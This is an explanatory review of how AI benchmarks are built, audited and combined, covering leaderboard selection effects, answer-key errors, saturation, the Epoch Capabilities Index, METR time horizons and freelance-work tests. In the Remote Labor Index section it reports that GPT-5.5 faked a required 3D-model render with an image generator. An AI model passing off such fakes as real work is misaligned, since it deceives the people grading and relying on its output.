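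The two sides are largely measuring different things. Luck affects ratings less as votes accumulate. To gain 100 points by picking the best of ten variants, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than luck produces, so voters would have to actually prefer some variants. LMArena thinks it is good for the site to help companies find the models people like best. Singh and colleagues worry that companies end up tailoring their models to Arena voters without improving them in general.

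"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a comparison between a model trained without Arena data and one trained on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, was 23.5% for the first model and 49.9% for the second, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on the Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the improvement failed to carry over to other tasks.

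Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this. LMArena said that any company may test several variants, and promised to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It still published results only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first replies for skipping the main issue, that companies could hide their weaker results. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the claim about private testing.

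### Claims that are broader than the test

Even a test with no marking errors can be misleading if its makers claim too much for it. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared "general" AI benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argued that ImageNet, a collection of photos, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, were also limited collections that people treated as measures of general ability. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this, because nobody has a complete list of tasks to draw a fair sample from.

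Bean and colleagues built on Raji's definition of a benchmark when they reviewed how researchers justify such claims. They narrowed 46,114 conference papers down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, which 29 experts then read.

- 78% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested.
- 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured it.
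- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally.

The choice of questions can narrow what a test measures in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model could do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

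*BetterBench*, a 2024 audit led by Anka Reuel at Stanford, rated 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices. Common failings included poor documentation, no tests of statistical significance and no scripts for repeating the results. These are mainly faults of reporting. A benchmark without a script may still give accurate scores, but outsiders will find them harder to check.

### How long benchmarks last

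Many benchmarks fall out of use before any model masters them. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. About half had results from fewer than three points in time. Among 1,079 longer series of record scores, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed nearly flat before jumping. An early plateau could mean that models had reached the ceiling or that researchers had lost interest. Because some series jumped after staying nearly flat, a flat line doesn't prove that AI has hit a limit.

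Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks that developers still use, and classed 29 as highly saturated. They turn their comparison of the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, into an index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

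Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. The total of 29 depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions. Their method treats the benchmark as if it had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points and an index of 0.78, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero.

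When the researchers tried using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation at a low level, so some of the 29 may still leave room for improvement.

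Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those less than two years old), but the trend was not statistically significant. New benchmarks can now be saturated almost as soon as they are released. When *TheoPhysEval* came out, it could hardly measure any improvement beyond GPT-6 Astra, although it still separated weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 50 problems.

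### Which faults change rankings and trends

Suppose the best model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions one year and 90% the next. If a random tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, and no model gives those wrong answers, the scores will be 54% and 81%. The models stay in the same order, but a gain of 30 points looks like 27, and the highest possible score is 90%. If the key is instead correct but contamination adds eight points to the second year's score, the gain looks like 38 points.

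| Fault | Effect on the order of models | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that affect all models alike | Little or none | Progress looks slower, with a false ceiling |
| Grader that rejects one style of answer | Can reverse it | Misleading if models change style |
| Contamination of all the newest models | Little among those models | Progress looks faster |
| Contamination of one model | Ranks that model too high | Progress looks faster if it holds the record |
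| Publishing the best of many attempts | Favours companies that try more often | Progress looks faster if attempts multiply |
| Too few questions | Close models can swap places | Small beside a large gain |
| Poor documentation | None by itself | None by itself |
| A claim broader than the test | None | None in the scores, but they show progress at something narrower |

Saturation affects the trend most, because scores near the ceiling can barely rise however much the models improve.

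### The defence of benchmarks and attempts to repair them

The audits provide little evidence that AI progress is an illusion created by bad tests. Wrong answer keys and strict graders usually lower scores, and the physics benchmarks had made strong models look weak. Contamination and selective publication raise scores, but the best available estimates of those effects are much smaller than the gains on major benchmarks over several years. Small differences between rival models are much less reliable than those gains.

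Chandra and colleagues also defend including questions that AI can already answer. They asked for problems that represent theoretical physics and did not reject any merely because a model could solve them. If test designers keep only the questions that current models fail, those models will score low however capable they are. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses but is a poor guide to how much of a field AI can handle.

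Another advantage of public benchmarks is that outsiders can find their faults. Truong and colleagues needed both the questions and the models' answers for their audit. To reduce the work of reviewing, they also tested having OpenAI's o1 check the first 100 GSM8K questions before people did. Of the questions o1 flagged as invalid, 98% were invalid. GSM8K is easy for o1, so it would probably be less reliable at reviewing research-level physics questions.

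Keeping questions private protects them from contamination but makes this kind of checking harder. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that private evaluations also carry risks, because the organisations that run them hide some or all of the process. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to be conclusive. They also found that benchmarks with more questions lasted longer, partly because of how their index is calculated, since more questions reduce the expected error. Expert-compiled benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, although the physics audit shows that expert authors still make many mistakes.

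Adding new questions is another remedy. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics papers, is designed to grow with dated questions from newly published research. The dates let users separate questions that appeared after a model's training from those that could have been in its training data. But, as when MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, new questions can change scores even when ability stays the same. The Arena receives new prompts every day, but Singh and colleagues found that many were the same as, or very similar to, prompts from earlier months.

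Third-party testing prevents developers from choosing the most flattering conditions, but it doesn't correct a faulty answer key or grader. Two outside evaluations of the same model can also differ widely. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave GPT-5.6-Sol 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while Ansari and colleagues gave it 83% before changing any of the questions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Ansari and colleagues used 56 of the 70 problems and had to work out their own answers when the official ones were unavailable.

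Error bars take little effort to add and help readers avoid overinterpreting small differences. In *TheoPhysEval*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 solved 26 of 50 problems without web access but only 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues traced much of the difference to a single sign error that spread through a set of linked problems. They had run each test only once, and a difference of five problems could easily be due to chance.

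However, an error bar covers only random variation. For a score of 32% on CritPt's 70 problems, the standard error is about six percentage points. That figure would have given readers reason to doubt a five-point lead, but no reason to expect that experts checking the answers would put the score above 80%.

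## Joining benchmarks into one scale

When the best models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers move on to a harder one, and the record of progress is interrupted. A long-term scale has to continue across these changes. Researchers can build one by averaging scores on whatever tests are current, or by estimating how hard each test is and using that to estimate how capable each model is.

### A weighted average and its versions

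The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and sorts them into four groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. In version 4.0, from January 2026, each group counts for a quarter of the total.

That version dropped three benchmarks on which the best models already scored very high, including MMLU-Pro, and added three harder ones, including the physics benchmark CritPt. The top models' values fell from about 73 to about 50, although the models were the same. Values from before and after the change can't be joined into one line, just as they couldn't be when MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU.

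Artificial Analysis can avoid this by running older models on the new tests, but only if those models are still available. The new tests also reveal little about the oldest models. Almost any model from 2023 would score close to zero on CritPt, for example, so the scores would not show which of those models was better.

A plain average also requires a score for every model on every benchmark. If one model averages 80% on easy tests and another averages 60% on hard ones, the averages alone don't show which model is better. Comparing the models requires an estimate of how much harder the second model's tests were.

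### Capability and difficulty on the same scale

Testing specialists have long had this problem with pupils who sit different exam papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI by treating each benchmark as one large question. Their formula became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

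score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted score is σ(2 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−0.8), or about 31%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get σ(1.3), or about 79%. With a slope of 4, the same two models would score about 17% and 93%.

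A steep test separates models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty. A model has to gain about 13 points on the index to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, which tests whether models can write programs for unusual machine learning problems.

### How models link old tests to new ones

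Models that have taken more than one test link those tests. Imagine an old test with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's capability is 1. Model B scores 88%, so B's capability is 2. B also scores 27% on a new test with the same slope, so the formula gives that test a difficulty of 2.5. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. C is therefore two units above A, although they never took the same test.

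The example assumes that the new test's slope is known. With only one shared model, a low score could mean a high difficulty or a different slope, so researchers need several shared models. In practice, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

Some of the data Epoch AI published around the index's launch in late 2025 illustrate the links. OTIS is a practice contest in the style of the AIME math competition, and the FrontierMath column excludes the hardest tier.

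| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3, high setting (April 2025) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, medium setting (August 2025) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but other models link their tests. GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and OTIS, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has scores on both OTIS and FrontierMath. Each test is informative over a different range. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, scores rose by 77 percentage points on OTIS but only nine on FrontierMath. Between o3 and GPT-5, they rose by three points on OTIS and 15 on FrontierMath.

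### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

As with Elo ratings, the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. In the GPT-4 example, 2 × (1.60 − 2) and 1 × (3.20 − 4) both equal −0.8.

The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between ECI values are therefore no more meaningful than those between Elo ratings.

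### What the first fit found

The first fit covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Using existing scores kept the method cheap, but many came from outside sources that had tested different models with different supporting software.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), equivalent to about 13 points on the current scale. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method uses no information about dates or computing power, so the steady upward trend was not built in.

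On benchmarks with more than 40 results, a single number predicted scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation between models. But the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photos were taken, while Google's models did the reverse.

Capability also correlated with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model can complete it half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures, then tested it on the rest. The line had an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Combining benchmarks evidently helps, but part of the agreement must come from both measures rising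 over time.

Other weaknesses come from using whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would give it about twice the weight without adding any data. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because no model has yet scored well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

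### The current index

Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks by June 2026. It still uses the same formula for the index, but now estimates it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch publishes the average of that range as the model's ECI, along with a 90% interval.

The new method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because Epoch AI uses them to define the scale. Every other model's margin of error shows how uncertain its position is relative to those two.

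All the values are estimated together, so a model's ECI can shift when new results for other models arrive. A trend plot should therefore use values from a single release of the data.

Separate indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the main index. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indices help people choose a model for a particular job, since a specialised model can be excellent in its field and still have a low general score.

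### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a scale with a more familiar unit, time. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from seconds to many hours of work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An AI system tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

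chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. This is almost Epoch AI's formula, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

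Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, and β is 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. Its chance of success is about 77% on one-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed four times in five, is about 48 minutes.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work on its own. Systems usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

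The human times also come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code could often do the work much faster, so an eight-hour horizon isn't equivalent to an experienced employee's working day.

#### Different fields, different horizons

METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. In 2025, models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but METR estimated their horizon for operating a computer through its screen at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A single horizon therefore applies only to the kind of task used to measure it.

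The same problem affects attempts to predict horizons from the ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such predictions with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for AI on the companies' own research tasks. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

#### How precise the figures are

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest.

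The margins of error grew as models approached the longest tasks in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Technical choices also mattered more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. By May 2026, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

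The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. The doubling time could change if stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, but the analysis could not test whether they had.

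#### The figures for November 2026

METR then introduced a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They also report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when METR tested them on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

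### Whether either scale has units of capability

The ECI rises in a roughly straight line, while time horizons rise faster and faster. In 2026, two essays questioned whether either trend shows how fast AI capability is growing. In February, Lizka Vaintrob argued in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units, and doubted that combining many of them would cancel out the distortions. Twenty similar benchmarks may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence. Vaintrob was more comfortable with time horizons, because hours of human work are a real quantity. In August, *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extended the criticism to both scales.

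#### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve converts gaps in scores into gaps in capability, and other S-shaped curves would convert them differently. Suppose the best model's score on one test rises from 27% to 50%, then 73%, then 88% over three years. The table shows the gains in capability that three common curves would imply, each in its own units.

| Curve | First year | Second year | Third year | Apparent trend |
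|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Steady |
| Complementary log-log, which reaches 100% more abruptly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Slowing |
| Log-log, its mirror image | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Speeding up |

If every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, data from many overlapping tests can rule out some curves, because one shape has to fit all the tests. That assumption is hard to justify for tests as different as GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

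Lewis thinks the choice of curve is a fairly small problem in practice, because other reasonable curves would give much the same broad picture. The choice matters more for judging whether progress is steady or speeding up, which depends on comparing the sizes of gaps.

Giving every test the same slope would make the units clearer. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every test, much as a given lead in Elo points implies the same odds against any opponent. ECI's slopes differ, so a gain of five points multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Even with equal slopes, the unit would describe success on benchmark questions, and researchers would still have to show how that relates to broader capability.

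#### Tests that follow the models

Designers write new benchmarks to tell apart the models available at the time. They might write tests that distinguish smaller differences if progress slowed, and tests that cover a wider range if it sped up. The formula can allow for this through the slopes, but again only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape.

Lewis compares the ECI to the scales that school testers build to track children's progress from year to year as the tests get harder. Depending on how the scale is built, the same children can seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older. Those testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas Epoch AI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and has no scores for most combinations of the two.

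#### A straight line and an exponential

The straight line and the exponential are largely the same graph drawn in different units. Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two scales, with the time horizon in minutes, is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Raising capability by 0.55 units, the average gain in a year, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6.

| Capability | Time horizon | Increase in the horizon |
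|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 4 minutes | – |
| 2.15 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2.70 | 218 minutes | 189 minutes |

The steps are equal in the first column and grow rapidly in the last, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends on which scale is used. Lewis found the same relationship in METR's own data, where each extra six percentage points on the task set corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

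Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs could grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child might work out 7 × 8 in a minute, while an adult outside mathematics could need weeks of study to answer one question from a doctoral exam. If difficulty and time are related this way, a steady gain in ability would produce exponential growth in the length of the tasks a person or a model can do.

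Treating hours as units of capability also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so measured in minutes, AI progressed more between these two versions than from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. But on the 80% horizon, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress, so the extreme comparison partly reflects a noisy estimate.

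#### How Epoch AI and METR interpret their scales

Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value means nothing by itself. But it describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI, and that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis's objection applies most strongly to this last claim, which assumes that equal gaps in ECI reflect equal differences in capability.

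METR defends its exponential trend because it fits the data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. It saw no sign of a slowdown that would justify fitting a curve that levels off. This is good evidence about how time horizons have grown, but it doesn't show that an hour of human work is a unit of capability. METR itself warns against using the figures to judge whether AI can do whole jobs.

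A time horizon has a true zero, and "twice as long" has a clear meaning for the tasks tested. METR's scale is therefore better for questions about human time, such as the length of programming assignment a company can give a model. But the same multiple can be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

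### Whether the 2024 acceleration came from the tests

Both scales show progress speeding up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' capability and found that growth rose around April from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, an acceleration of about 1.95 times. Over a similar period, the doubling time for time horizons seemed to fall from seven months to four, an acceleration of 1.75 times. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an obvious possible cause.

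Lewis suggests that a change in the tests may have produced both results. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding them to the ECI shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards what the new models did well. On average, the slopes of these benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

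METR's original task set is joined in a similar way. The shortest quarter of the tasks comes from one collection and most of the others from another, and the acceleration begins roughly where models finish the short ones. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed about 36% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps could therefore look like acceleration on the longer tasks.

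Some of the evidence fits this explanation. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. The best models' horizons also rose from about five minutes in 2023 to about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, mostly within the range where Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

Ignoring the difference in slopes could have made steady progress look 1.5 times as fast, leaving a real acceleration of about 1.3 times. Ho and colleagues did estimate the slopes, which should remove much of the distortion, but their method also penalised extreme values. Without that penalty, Lewis found that the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep. A distortion of that size could explain the whole acceleration.

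A fixed test avoids the problem of a changing mix. On OTIS, the best score in the table above rose from 1% in March 2023 to 7% in June 2024 and 84% in April 2025. The logarithm of the odds of success rose about three times as fast after June 2024 as before. The exact ratio is unreliable because 1% is such a low score, but it stays above two if that score is doubled or halved. This is good evidence that AI started improving faster at competition mathematics. It doesn't establish whether capability in general also sped up, because reasoning models should help most in mathematics.

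Growth also stayed fast after models passed the range in which Fithian found little difference in difficulty. Horizons rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling roughly every four months. A steeper response on long tasks could still explain some of this growth, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The statistical evidence for a break in the ECI is weaker than the graph suggests. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration in the real data was also slightly below their twofold threshold. The estimated break came about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning models are only part of the cause.

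The choice of tests probably explains part of the 2024 acceleration. The two scales may share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The OTIS scores make it likely that some of the acceleration was real. Researchers could learn more by running models from before and after 2024 on a broad set of tests that predate 2024 and on which scores could still rise.

The same dispute returned in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's models on a capability index called the AECI. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart with different groups of models. The data also fitted a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't easily settle which version is right, because Anthropic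 had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### More than one dimension

A single scale also fails when two test-takers each do better on a different test, because the one ranked as more capable should do better on both. For example, most people do very well on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on the hard science questions of GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

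Researchers can give each test-taker several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, the formula becomes

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ show how much the test depends on each ability and d is its difficulty. Suppose a person has 2 for puzzles and −1 for science, and a model has −1 and 2. On a pure puzzle test with a difficulty of 0, the person would score 88% and the model 27%. On a pure science test, the scores would be reversed. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one, as in an ordinary average.

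In August 2026, researchers built a version of the ECI with four abilities and included groups of people as test-takers. The abilities seem to be abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks as an agent, and older question-answering tests, judging by the benchmarks that depended on each most. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale. It ranked the best models above every group of people on science, but below human experts on abstract puzzles. That ranking predates GPT-6 Astra, which outdid most human testers on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September.

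The extra detail requires more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six per test-taker, and several different sets of abilities fitted them. The researchers therefore required the estimates to rate experts at least as high as average people on every ability, and favoured estimates in which each new model in a family improved on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the predicted dates for AI overtaking them by months or years.

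Another problem was that nobody had run the latest models on the older question-answering tests, where people had scored higher than models. Running them on those tests would cost little and would show whether the human lead was real.

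## Whether test scores match performance on real work

Combining benchmarks into one scale gives a longer record of progress, but it can't show whether high scores carry over to work outside the benchmarks. Researchers have checked this by giving AI systems freelance projects, comparing their output with professionals' work, asking software maintainers to review AI-written code, and timing programmers with and without AI. A different kind of evidence came in autumn 2026, when AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

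### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the job. An AI system gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the system succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the system succeeds.

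In October 2025 the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Most were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the AI systems' deliverables poor in quality and more than a third incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
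|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the overall rise reflects better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. Comparisons within one round of results are safer. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each score about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's 41.3%. With 240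 projects, the standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about three points, so chance can't explain the difference.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also rechecked every AI deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

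Human evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, so grading one system takes about 140 hours. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge calibrated on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D model, and AI systems are weak at that kind of computer use. The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could help track relative progress.

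Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent all of that every time, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelancer's price of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would mean a cost of about $360 per success. Neither estimate includes the time the client would spend finding out which projects failed.

The projects average 29 hours of human work, about the same as a random sample of Upwork jobs, but they cover only 23 of the site's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork, tutoring and anything else that requires talking to the client. They also included only work that evaluators could see or hear in a web browser, which favours design, video and audio. Within this mix, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI, which conflicts with the assumption behind time horizons. Current models can finish in minutes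 some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of occupations. It includes 44 well-paid occupations done mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes about seven hours and produces a document, such as a price quotation or an investigator's report. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without being told which is which.

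The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. It lost to the human expert in about a quarter of comparisons, but the percentage doesn't show how serious those losses were. A report with clumsy formatting and a report with an invented figure each count as one loss, though the second could do a client far more harm.

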